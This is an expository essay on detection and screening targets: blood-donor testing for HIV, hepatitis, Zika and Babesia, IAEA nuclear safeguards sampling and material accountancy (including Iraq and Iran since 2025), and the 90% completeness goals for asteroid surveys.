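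Medicines such as lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for up to six months, can also interfere with the detection of an early infection. American blood services now require anyone who has taken lenacapavir to wait two years after the last dose before donating.

### Nucleic acid testing and pooled samples

The UK introduced NAT for hepatitis C in 1999, HIV in 2002 and hepatitis B in 2009, according to slides from NHSBT, the blood service for England. Services that cannot afford NAT still rely on older tests with longer windows. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study from Benin, gives standard lengths for these windows, and applying them to British repeat donors shows roughly how much NAT reduces the risk.

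| | Window without NAT | UK window with NAT | Risk per million without NAT | Risk per million with NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 66 days | 4 days | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| HIV | 22 days | 9 days | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Hepatitis B | 56 days | 30 days | 1.7 | 0.9 |

(The hepatitis C row uses incidence for 2019 to 2024, when two repeat donors turned positive.)

NAT shortens the window period for hepatitis C far more than for the other viruses, but at today's incidence it keeps out about ten times as many donations infected with hepatitis B as with hepatitis C, because more donors catch hepatitis B.

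NAT is expensive, so many laboratories mix plasma from several donations and test the pool. They release every donation in a negative pool and test a positive pool further to find the infected donation. The Shenzhen laboratory used pools of eight and needed 1,252 test kits for 10,009 donations. British services use pools of 24, which cuts 1.7 million tests a year to about 71,000, plus the retests.

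Pooling also dilutes the virus. In a pool of 24, an infected donor's virus has to reach 24 times the concentration before the test can detect it, which takes 4.6 doublings. Early in an HIV infection the virus doubles about every 20 hours, so pooling lengthens the window by almost four days. Hepatitis B doubles about every two and a half days, so pooling adds more than 11 days. At British incidence, testing each donation individually would catch about one more HIV donation every 14 years and perhaps two more hepatitis B donations every three years. It would take some 1.6 million extra tests a year.

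A service can also use both methods. *Hepatitis C General update on NAT vs serology* (Vermeulen, 2025) describes one option for hepatitis C, in which blood that goes directly to patients is tested individually and plasma used to make medicines is tested in pools of 16. Manufacturing includes steps that inactivate or remove viruses, so a missed infection in the plasma is less likely to reach a patient.

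### Zika: testing every donation

Zika virus spreads mainly through mosquito bites. Infection is usually mild, but during pregnancy it can severely damage the baby's brain. Donor testing began in Puerto Rico in early 2016, during an epidemic. Later that year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended individual NAT to all 50 states, although most had no local transmission.

Saá and colleagues (2018), in *Investigational Testing for Zika Virus among U.S. Blood Donors*, reported the American Red Cross's results for the 15 months to September 2017. The Red Cross screened 4,325,889 donations and confirmed nine as positive, about 1 in 480,000. One came from a donor who had received an experimental Zika vaccine. The programme cost about $42 million, according to NEJM Journal Watch, or $5.3 million for each of the other eight positives.

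Six of those eight donors had caught the virus while travelling and only two in Florida, so testing only where Zika was spreading would have missed most of them. Pooling donations looked like a safer way to reduce the number of tests, though the evidence was weak. Only four of the nine positives showed clear signs of early infection, with virus on a repeat test and no early antibodies. The Red Cross was able to retest three of those four in pools and detected all three, but with so few samples, the sensitivity of pooled testing could have been as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

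The FDA recommended switching to testing donations in pools in July 2018. NEJM Journal Watch reports that testing had by then found 257 positive donations in Puerto Rico and 54 in the rest of the country. The epidemic had faded, and the FDA dropped the testing recommendation in 2021.

### Babesia: testing in selected states

*Babesia* is a parasite that ticks carry, mostly in the north-eastern United States and the upper Midwest. It lives in red blood cells, and most infected donors have no symptoms and never learn that they have it. FDA's *Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Transfusion-Transmitted Babesiosis* (2019) reports more than 200 infections from transfusions since 1980, about 20% of them fatal. It requires year-round nucleic acid testing (NAT) of donations collected in 14 states and Washington, D.C. For platelets and plasma, blood services may instead use an approved treatment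 that inactivates the parasite.

In 2015 the FDA's advisers supported antibody testing in every state, with NAT added in the states at highest risk. The FDA's own risk assessment later favoured using both tests, but only in the high-risk states. In 2018 the manufacturer of the only licensed antibody test withdrew it, leaving only NAT.

The places on the list account for about 95% of reported transfusion cases but only about a quarter of the US population. If donations are distributed in proportion to population, extending testing to the other states would roughly quadruple the number of tests to reach the remaining 5% of cases. Finding each of those cases would take more than 50 times as many tests as finding one in the listed places.

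The 95% figure is not certain, because doctors in states without the parasite may not think to test for it. Some cases in those states come from donors who lived in or visited a high-risk state, or from blood shipped out of one. Where blood services don't test donations, the FDA recommends asking donors whether they have ever tested positive for *Babesia*. Donors who caused past transfusion cases did not know they were infected, so this question probably identifies few infected donors.

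Selective testing also becomes outdated when a disease spreads. US services test each donor only once for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America, which makes sense if donors caught it abroad before their first donation. But Saifee and colleagues note that insects have infected people in eight states, and Texas alone recorded 50 confirmed or probable local cases from 2013 to 2023. A donor who catches the disease after a negative first test will not be tested again. A more flexible draft policy for malaria is described in AABB's *FDA Draft Guidance Proposes Selective Donor Testing Strategy for Malaria Risk* (2025). Services would test former residents of malarial countries once, but at each donation would test anyone who had travelled to one in the past 12 months. That policy depends on donors reporting their travel accurately.

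### What safer blood is worth

The Alliance of Blood Operators, an international network of blood services, developed a risk-based framework for decisions like these. A service using it defines the problem, lists its options and assesses how each would affect infections, patients' health and costs. The service also considers ethics, public trust and the blood supply, and consults the people affected. Under the framework's principles, no service can eliminate all risk, and spending should be in proportion to the risk and to how far a measure would reduce it. The framework sets no maximum cost per year of life gained, so a service can still choose an expensive test if it can justify the choice.

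Blood services often pay for screening that exceeds the usual limits on cost-effectiveness. US services have screened all donations for West Nile virus since 2003, at a cost that *Transfusion-transmitted infections* puts at four times the accepted American threshold for medical procedures. British advisers, by contrast, declined to recommend national SCID screening when its cost was about three times their own limit. Zika testing was probably much worse value than either. Each positive donation cost $5.3 million to find, so at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a common American benchmark, finding it would have to save 53 years of healthy life. A baby spared severe brain damage might gain that much, but few transfusion patients are pregnant, and not every positive donation would infect its recipient.

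Defenders of higher spending argue that blood is different because the health service itself supplies the hazard. A bleeding patient cannot inspect the blood or look for a safer supply. An infected patient may also infect others, and a scandal could frighten away patients and donors. These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't establish how much more.

The economists reply that a year of life lost for want of another treatment matters just as much. Some of those treatments are in transfusion medicine. A review that Saifee and colleagues summarise found that giving red cells only at lower blood counts reduced patients' exposure to transfusion by 42%, without raising 30-day deaths in most settings. Patients with heart attacks or brain injuries may do worse under this policy. For other patients, avoiding an unnecessary transfusion saves money and removes the risk from every virus, including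 those that have no test.

### The cost of waiting for a better test

The case for near-zero tolerance rests largely on the harm done when Britain was slow to act. The Infected Blood Inquiry estimated in *The Report* (2024) that transfusions infected about 26,800 people with hepatitis C between 1970 and 1991. It attributed more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue, and found that decision-makers had failed to put patient safety first.

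Researchers published a hepatitis C antibody test in April 1989. Japan began screening donations that November, Australia in February 1990 and the United States in May. Britain started in September 1991, which the Infected Blood Inquiry considered 18 months too late. Pilot trials had shown by January 1990 that the test was workable, but the government's advisory committee waited for American approval, then for a comparison of two tests. The health service later waited to evaluate improved versions. Officials also worried about money and about false positives, which would mean counselling healthy donors, and one wrote that delay "can only help".

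Robert Perry, a committee member, told the inquiry that "the best became an enemy of the good". The inquiry agreed. The first test missed some infections, but it would have caught many, and the health service could have compared better tests while using it. The judge in an earlier lawsuit had also chosen March 1990 as the date by which screening should have begun, based on what the public was entitled to expect. In that case, the blood authority's lawyers did not argue that hepatitis C screening had cost too much.

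Cost-effectiveness doesn't support the delay either. In the first months of British screening, 0.39% of donations tested positive twice for hepatitis C, nearly 2,000 times the rate of confirmed Zika positives in the Red Cross study. Even if nine in ten of those results were false, hepatitis C would still have been almost 200 times as common as Zika, and it can cause cirrhosis and liver cancer. The inquiry's findings are therefore strong evidence for acting quickly with an imperfect test against a common and serious infection, but much weaker evidence for unlimited spending to remove the last case in a million.

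An unfamiliar virus is harder to judge because a blood service has to decide whether to test before it knows how many donors are infected. The FDA's early response to Zika was close to what the inquiry thought Britain should have done about hepatitis C, since the agency started with an investigational test and collected evidence while using it. By September 2017 the evidence included more than four million donations, of which only nine had tested positive, yet individual testing continued until the following summer. An agency that begins testing as a precaution could limit the cost of continued testing by deciding at the start how low the yield must fall, and how long it must stay there, before testing stops.

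## Nuclear safeguards and the 90 per cent detection target

Unlike a virus in a blood test, a government that wants a nuclear weapon can plan around inspections. It can falsify records at a plant that inspectors visit, or build a plant they don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is responsible for detecting both. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must let the agency verify, through checks called safeguards, that its peaceful nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

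### What the agency verifies

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for safeguards in states that have accepted them on all their nuclear material: to detect diversion of declared material at declared sites, undeclared production at those sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that a government was building a bomb.

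Most of the routine work resembles a financial audit. The operator of a plant records how much nuclear material it holds, and the government reports the totals to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors check these records by counting the containers and measuring some of the contents. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The agency also hopes to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. It considers deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to increase as the agency gets better at detecting diversion.

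### Quantities, times and probabilities

The agency plans inspections around three numbers. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Detection time is how long the agency has to notice that the material is gone. Detection probability is the chance that it will notice.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) count as direct-use materials, because a state could make a weapon from them without further enrichment. Low-enriched and natural uranium are indirect-use materials. The earlier edition of the glossary, which the IAEA (2002) dated 2001, gives these values:

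| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
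| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The 2001 edition allowed longer detection times where the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

The same edition set detection probability at 90% for "high" and 20% for "low", with a false-alarm probability of 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a "medium" level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability. It also separates the two steps of detection, which are picking a falsified item (the selection probability) and then recognising that it is false (the identification probability). For a declared stock of material, these correspond to coverage and sensitivity.

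The 90% level is therefore one of several, and the agency now chooses the level for each country. It draws up an internal plan for each state, which may specify how likely inspectors must be to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. One possible inspection requirement, given as an example in the 2022 glossary, is a 50% chance of detecting gross falsification of fresh reactor fuel. Because the plans are internal, outsiders cannot easily check which level applies to which country.

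The IAEA's basic safeguards document calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defines neither phrase. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, worked on the problem for several years and proposed the original values in 1977. The group called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

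### How many containers to measure

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium according to the operator's records. To obtain 8 kg, the state has to empty eight cans, and it may refill them with something that looks similar. An inspector who has time to measure only some of the cans chooses n at random.

Each emptied can has a chance of 1 − n/200 of being outside the sample. If the eight cans are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are outside it is (1 − n/200)⁸. More generally, let N be the number of items, D the number that must be falsified to obtain one significant quantity, and β the accepted chance of missing all of them. Then

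β = (1 − n/N)ᴰ, which rearranges to n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

The agency uses this as its basic formula and rounds the answer up to a whole number. For 90% detection in the example, β is 0.1. The eighth root of 0.1 is 0.7499, so n is 200 × 0.2501, or 50.02, which rounds up to 51.

| Detection probability | Cans to measure if the state must falsify eight | Cans to measure if it must falsify only one |
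|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 40 |
| 50% | 17 | 100 |
| 90% | 51 | 180 |
| 99% | 88 | 198 |

The formula slightly overstates the chance of missing all eight emptied cans, because each one that falls outside the sample leaves fewer places there for the others. An exact calculation shows that sampling 50 cans is enough for 90% detection.

Moving from 90% to 99% detection cuts the chance of a miss tenfold but requires measuring only 37 more cans. The proportion of cans to measure depends on D, not on the size of the store, and D stays the same for similar cans because a bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium however much the state owns. A store of 2,000 similar cans would need 501 measurements for 90% detection, about a quarter of the total, which is the same proportion as for a store of 200.

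In the last column, each can holds 8 kg instead of 1 kg, so the state would need to falsify only one. The chance of catching it would equal the fraction of cans that the inspector measured, so a 90% chance would require measuring 180 of the 200 cans. Sampling saves effort only when a violation leaves several traces, and this limitation also applies to hazards other than plutonium.

Repeated inspections raise the 20% chance of detection. If inspectors drew a fresh sample of six cans each month and the emptied cans stayed in the store, the chance of detection would pass 90% after 10 visits. But by then the state would have had the plutonium for most of a year, far longer than the one-month goal.

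### Gross, partial and bias defects

The state could remove only some of the material from the cans. The agency classifies falsified items by how much is missing. A gross defect is an item missing all or most of its material. A partial defect still contains some fraction of the declared amount, and a bias defect is missing only a small fraction.

In the example, the state could obtain its 8 kg by emptying eight cans, by taking half the plutonium from 16, or by taking 40 g from every can in the store. Spreading the theft makes inspectors more likely to pick a falsified can. With 16 half-empty cans, the formula gives a sample of 27 for 90% detection, and if the state has tampered with all 200, a sample of one is enough to include a falsified can. But inspectors then have to distinguish 960 g of plutonium from 1,000 g. A quick radiation reading accurate to within 10% would reveal an empty can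 but not a missing 40 g.

Inspectors therefore use a fast, rough measurement on many cans to find gross defects and a slower, more precise one on a few to find bias defects. The precise method may involve sending a small sample to a laboratory for chemical analysis.

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified can they measure, so a 90% target does not guarantee 90% detection in practice. If they recognised only half, a sample of 51 cans would have about a 66% chance of detecting the removal of eight cans' worth of material.

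Making the measurement more sensitive also produces false alarms. If an inspector measured 51 correctly declared cans with a test that wrongly flags 5% of such cans, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93%. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per can, it would still be 40%. Each false alarm leads to more measurements and possibly a dispute with a government that has done nothing wrong.

### Material unaccounted for

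Counting cans does not work in a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium. The plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid before it becomes powder. Inspectors have to treat it as an accountant treats cash, and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The material balance would be zero if measurements were perfect and no plutonium were lost. In practice it almost never is, because every term includes measurement error and some plutonium sticks to the equipment. A state could therefore remove plutonium, record the shortfall honestly, and hope that the agency blames poor measurement.

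In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much a large plant, Rokkasho in Japan, could lose in this way. Lyman (2005) explains the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and the expected measurement uncertainty was 1%. On about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is a standard error of roughly 75 kg.

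Limiting false alarms to 5% requires an alarm threshold of 1.645 standard errors, or a measured shortfall of 123 kg. The true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm. The smallest loss that could be reliably detected from the books is therefore 3.29 × 75 kg. Miller's figure was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

The chance of detecting a smaller loss is very low. If a state removed 8 kg over the year, there would be about a 6% chance of an alarm, compared with 5% if it removed nothing. To detect 8 kg reliably, measurements would have to be about 30 times more accurate. Repeating them would reduce only random errors, which cancel out over many readings. A systematic error, such as one caused by a badly calibrated tank gauge, shifts every reading in the same direction.

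Taking inventory more often reduces the smallest loss that can be detected. With a 1% error on one month's plutonium, that loss would be about 20 kg, still two and a half significant quantities, and errors in measuring the stock inside the plant would add to this. When Lyman wrote, physical inventories normally took place once a year.

Actual plants have had large unexplained shortfalls. At a Japanese plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, material unaccounted for reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the sealed boxes where staff handled plutonium, but the system for measuring that powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg. This was more than a significant quantity, so the measurements alone could not rule out diversion. The operator eventually shut the plant, spent $100 million cleaning or replacing the boxes, and reduced the discrepancy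 to less than 10 kg.

In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel it had received since 1977. A few months later it attributed 147 kg of this to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that the plant could have known those amounts so precisely. Both cases are evidence that the accounts could not have ruled out diversion, although Lyman does not present either as evidence that Japan diverted plutonium, and the explanations offered for them are plausible.

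An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England was close to a positive control. A pipe leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution, nearly 24 significant quantities, into a sealed part of the building. The plant's owner had claimed to track its plutonium in near real time. According to Lyman, nobody noticed the loss for eight months, although the European safeguards authority had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA. The accountants noticed it before the safety staff, whose instruments were partly broken. The accounting therefore detected a very large loss, but far too slowly to stop someone making a weapon from the missing plutonium.

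Besides accountancy, Rokkasho has cameras, seals and radiation detectors that someone removing plutonium would have to get past. These measures may well be more likely than the accounts to catch an 8 kg theft, but the 2001 glossary describes only accountancy's detection probability as quantifiable by the agency, so it is difficult to say whether the combined system reaches 90%.

### Whether the targets are strict enough

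Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, argues that the significant quantities are about eight times too high. The group estimates that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, a state would have to falsify only one can in the store of 1 kg cans, not eight, and inspectors would need to measure 180 cans instead of 51.

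The IAEA's definition allows for material lost during manufacture, which partly answers the objection. By the same estimates, a state with little technical skill would need 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, which would be more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. If the state lost a quarter of its plutonium in processing, it would need to start with 8 kg. The official figure is therefore reasonable for a beginner's first powerful bomb, but much too high for a skilled state or one that would settle for a smaller explosion. With an intermediate figure of 4 kg, inspectors would have to measure 88 cans.

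Cochran's criticism of the timing is harder to answer. He accepts the estimate that turning metal into weapon parts takes 7 to 10 days, because American workers in 1945 made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the agency's goal is to detect diversion within one month, so a state could finish the parts first even if the agency always met its goal. Cochran adds that neither nine days nor a month would give diplomats enough time to stop the programme. He also says that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because money was short and governments resisted.

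Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, thinks the agency should accept more false alarms in exchange for a higher chance of detection, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. This could work for cans, since inspectors can remeasure a suspicious one. It would do little for the annual accounts of a large reprocessing plant such as Rokkasho, because no alarm threshold makes the test useful when the measurement error is nearly ten times the amount at stake. If the agency raised an alarm at Rokkasho whenever any plutonium seemed to be missing, it would raise false alarms in half of all years in which nothing was taken, yet it would detect an 8 kg loss only 54% of the time.

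The IAEA says that safeguards provide credible rather than absolute assurance. This accurately describes what sampling and measurement can do, but it does not establish how much assurance is enough for a plant that handles nearly a thousand bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Critics such as Lyman conclude that nobody should run such plants until inspectors can safeguard them properly.

### The inspection game

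The number of states that divert plutonium depends partly on how likely they are to be caught, whereas the cut-off in newborn screening has no effect on how many babies have SCID. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir analysed the relationship between detection and diversion in *Inspection Games* (2002) using game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does.

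A simplified version has a state that gains G if it diverts material undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it, both compared with obeying the rules. If the detection probability is P, the expected value of diversion is

(1 − P) × G − P × L.

The state does better by complying when P, the chance of detection, is greater than G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from being caught. A 90% chance of detection deters any state whose gain would be less than nine times its loss. A 20% chance is enough only if the loss would be more than four times the gain. That could be true of a trading nation that depends on its allies, but a government that considers the bomb essential to its survival might accept a 90% chance of being caught.

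The loss L also depends on what happens after detection. If only half of detected violations led to a penalty, a 90% detection probability would deter no better than a 45% probability with certain punishment. Lyman reports that the agency has been reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, and that some have remained open for years or even decades. A government that has seen this may expect to escape punishment for a shortfall even if inspectors find it. Frequent false alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be accused anyway has less to gain from complying.

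Inspectors have to randomise because the state can respond to any pattern. If they always measured the 51 cans nearest the door, the state would empty eight at the back and the detection probability would be zero. A random sample makes every set of eight cans equally risky for the state to empty.

The timing of visits raises a similar problem. Suppose a team can visit one of three stores each month. If it follows a fixed rota, the state can divert material just after a visit and have three months before the next one. If the team draws a store at random each month, every store always has a one-in-three chance of a visit within the next month. However, a given store also has a 30% chance of going three months without a visit, which the rota would prevent. For plutonium that a state could turn into weapon parts in three weeks, the early chance of detection matters more than a guaranteed visit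 within three months.

In the model of Avenhaus and his co-authors, certain compliance cannot be a stable outcome unless the inspector can commit to an alarm rule in advance. Without that commitment, an inspector who was sure that the state was complying would do best never to raise an alarm, and diversion would then be safe. An inspector who announces the rule beforehand and sticks to it can make compliance the state's best choice. The agency should therefore be open about how thoroughly it inspects, but keep secret which cans it will measure.

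### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Random sampling requires a list to sample from. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared research reactors and nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting for the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. It included plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat that Iraq had never declared, and secret work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

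Better measurements of the declared fuel would not have revealed those plants. If a state can choose between a declared site where the detection probability is 90% and a secret one where it is 5%, the relevant figure is 5% rather than an average of the two, because the state will not choose at random.

Iraq's agreement gave the agency authority over all the country's nuclear material, declared or not, but inspections concentrated on what governments had declared. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform that aimed to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Inspectors started taking environmental samples, such as dust swiped from surfaces, which can contain tiny particles of undeclared enriched uranium. The agency could do this under existing agreements at places its inspectors already visited.

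Other measures needed new legal powers. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives the agency these powers in states that accept it. These states must report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999.

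Since the early 2000s the agency has also planned inspections for each state as a whole, an approach it calls the State-level concept. Analysts work out the routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable material. One route might be to divert declared used fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and convert it to metal at a hidden site. The state has to complete every step, so modest chances of detection at each one can combine into a larger chance overall. If inspectors had an independent 20% chance of detecting each of the first two steps and a 50% chance of detecting the last, they would have a 68% chance of detecting the scheme. But a state would look for the route with the lowest overall chance of detection, and analysts may not have thought of it.

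The agency may reduce inspections at some declared facilities once it has drawn the broader conclusion. This makes sense for used fuel, because a state without a secret reprocessing plant would struggle to extract the plutonium. It is harder to justify for plutonium already separated. Cochran estimates that a small shielded laboratory could turn several significant quantities of it into metal in a few days, and such a laboratory would be easy to hide. Lyman argues that the agency should not let the search for secret sites distract it from basic accountancy.

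Secret enrichment plants are also difficult to find. Miller, quoted by Cochran, estimated that a centrifuge plant producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year could fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. It would release very little uranium for environmental sampling to pick up. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity. The sampling formula cannot give a detection probability for hidden sites because N is unknown.

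### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of material they had already measured. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's main nuclear sites during a 12-day war, and Iran has not let inspectors return to those sites since.

Access to the rest of the programme recovered briefly. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board of governors that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had not begun to carry out an inspection agreement reached in Cairo and had declared it void. Another war began on 28 February 2026. Since that month, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany described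 in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA states that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. The 440.9 kg is enriched to 60%, so it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's goal was to detect diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had lacked continuous knowledge of the stockpile for about 17 months.

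Iran also has a declared enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the agency about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The declaration offers little reassurance, because it helps inspectors only if they can visit the plant.

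Iran's refusal of access is closer to a missing result, like a newborn's blood spot card that never reached the laboratory, than to a positive test for diversion. In safeguards, a missing result can still be a warning, and the 2001 glossary lists denial of access among possible anomalies. The refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime, because Iran has another reason to keep its sites closed. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. The residual risk is the same whichever explanation is right, because the agency can't see the uranium.

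Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The four Western governments maintain that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. In a joint statement in November, Iran, Russia and China argued that inspections could resume fully only after attacks and threats against Iran had ended. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again rejected the demand for inspections because the agency refused to condemn the strikes.

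If inspectors return, they will have to measure the stockpile again and compare it with records from before the war. Some of the uranium may be buried or damaged, and any they cannot recover will count as unaccounted for. By the agency's measure, 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for a weapon, and the highly enriched stockpile contains more than ten times that amount. If 25 kg were missing, inspectors might not be able to tell whether it was under the rubble or somewhere else.

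## Asteroid surveys and the 90 per cent completeness goal

Asteroids do not evade detection, whereas a government can move uranium to a place that inspectors don't search. Astronomers can therefore search for dangerous asteroids over decades, and their earlier findings remain useful. They measure progress by completeness, the share of all objects above a given size that they have found. Completeness is a form of coverage, but it is difficult to measure because nobody knows the total number of objects.

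### Two goals set by size

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun. About a fifth of these objects are potentially hazardous, meaning their orbits pass within 7.5 million km of Earth's. The rest could become dangerous only if their orbits shifted, which usually takes thousands of years.

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across by the end of 2008. An impact by a much larger object could cause a worldwide catastrophe. A NASA official told Congress that year that the 1997 discovery rate was barely a tenth of what the goal required. In 2011, nearly three years after the deadline, NASA announced that astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 km across.

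The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 set a harder goal. It gave NASA 15 years, until 30 December 2020, to catalogue 90% of near-Earth objects measuring 140 m or more (GovInfo). Congress acknowledged in a 2022 law that NASA had missed this goal (GovInfo).

### How NASA's advisers arrived at 140 metres

The 140 m figure comes from NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). A team of astronomers and engineers estimated how many people asteroids of each size would kill in an average year, then looked for a survey that would remove most of that hazard at a reasonable cost.

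The team estimated that there were 14,400 potentially hazardous asteroids about 125 m across, each with an 8.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year. One should therefore hit about every 8,300 years. The blast would destroy everything within 35 km, an area that would hold about 45,000 people if the world's six billion were spread evenly over Earth's surface. Dividing 45,000 deaths by 8,300 years gives an average of about 5.5 a year.

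The team made similar estimates for tsunamis, and for impacts large enough to disrupt the global climate. These are its central figures for a selection of sizes:

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Land damage, people per year | Tsunamis, people per year | Global effects, people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 1,600 years | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 m | 8,300 years | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 250 m | 42,000 years | 2.5 | 25.5 | 0 |
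| 500 m | 216,000 years | 2.0 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 1 km | 1.1 million years | 1.5 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2 km | 5.6 million years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 214 |
| All sizes, including those not shown | | 61 | 182 | 1,011 |

(The tsunami column counts everyone living in the flooded area. Most would probably escape, so the team treated it as a measure of property damage.)

Global effects made up about 80% of the total risk, which is why the 1 km goal came first. The team expected the surveys then under way to cut the risk from global effects from 1,011 to 88 people a year by 2008, but to cut the risk from land impacts and tsunamis by only 15%. That would leave a risk of about 300 people a year, about 70% of it from land impacts and tsunamis. The team proposed removing 90% of the risk from asteroids smaller than 1 km, and calculated that a catalogue of 90% of potentially hazardous objects above 140 m would achieve this.

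Finding 90% of the objects larger than 140 m can remove 90% of the total damage only because telescopes tend to find larger objects first. By the team's estimates, objects smaller than 140 m caused about a sixth of the land and tsunami damage. If a survey removed 60% of that sixth, it would have to remove 96% of the damage from larger objects to reach 90% overall. It can do this while finding only 90% of the larger objects because the ones it misses are mostly close to 140 m and do less damage.

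Cost only loosely determined the 90% figure. The team called it a "realistic goal" and found several systems that could reach it in 7 to 20 years for $236 million to $397 million. It valued a life at $1.6 million, which it took as the world average, and found that in its central case every system it considered would pay for itself within a year.

A single 1 m telescope in Hawaii would cost $32 million and yield benefits of about $4.1 billion in ten years, while a 1 m telescope in orbit would cost $223 million and yield about $4.6 billion. The Hawaiian telescope's benefits would be 131 times its cost, but spending another $191 million on the orbital telescope would add benefits worth only about two and a half times that amount. The extra spending would still be worthwhile on these figures, but the case for it is much more sensitive to errors in the estimated hazard.

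### Counting asteroids that nobody has found

The 2005 law measures completeness against "statistically predicted populations", so the result depends on how well astronomers can estimate the number of objects they haven't seen.

One way to estimate a catalogue's completeness is to count re-detections. If a telescope scans the sky for a month and 40% of the asteroids it detects in a given size range are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 40% complete for that size range. If the catalogue lists 10,000 such asteroids, the total population is about 25,000.

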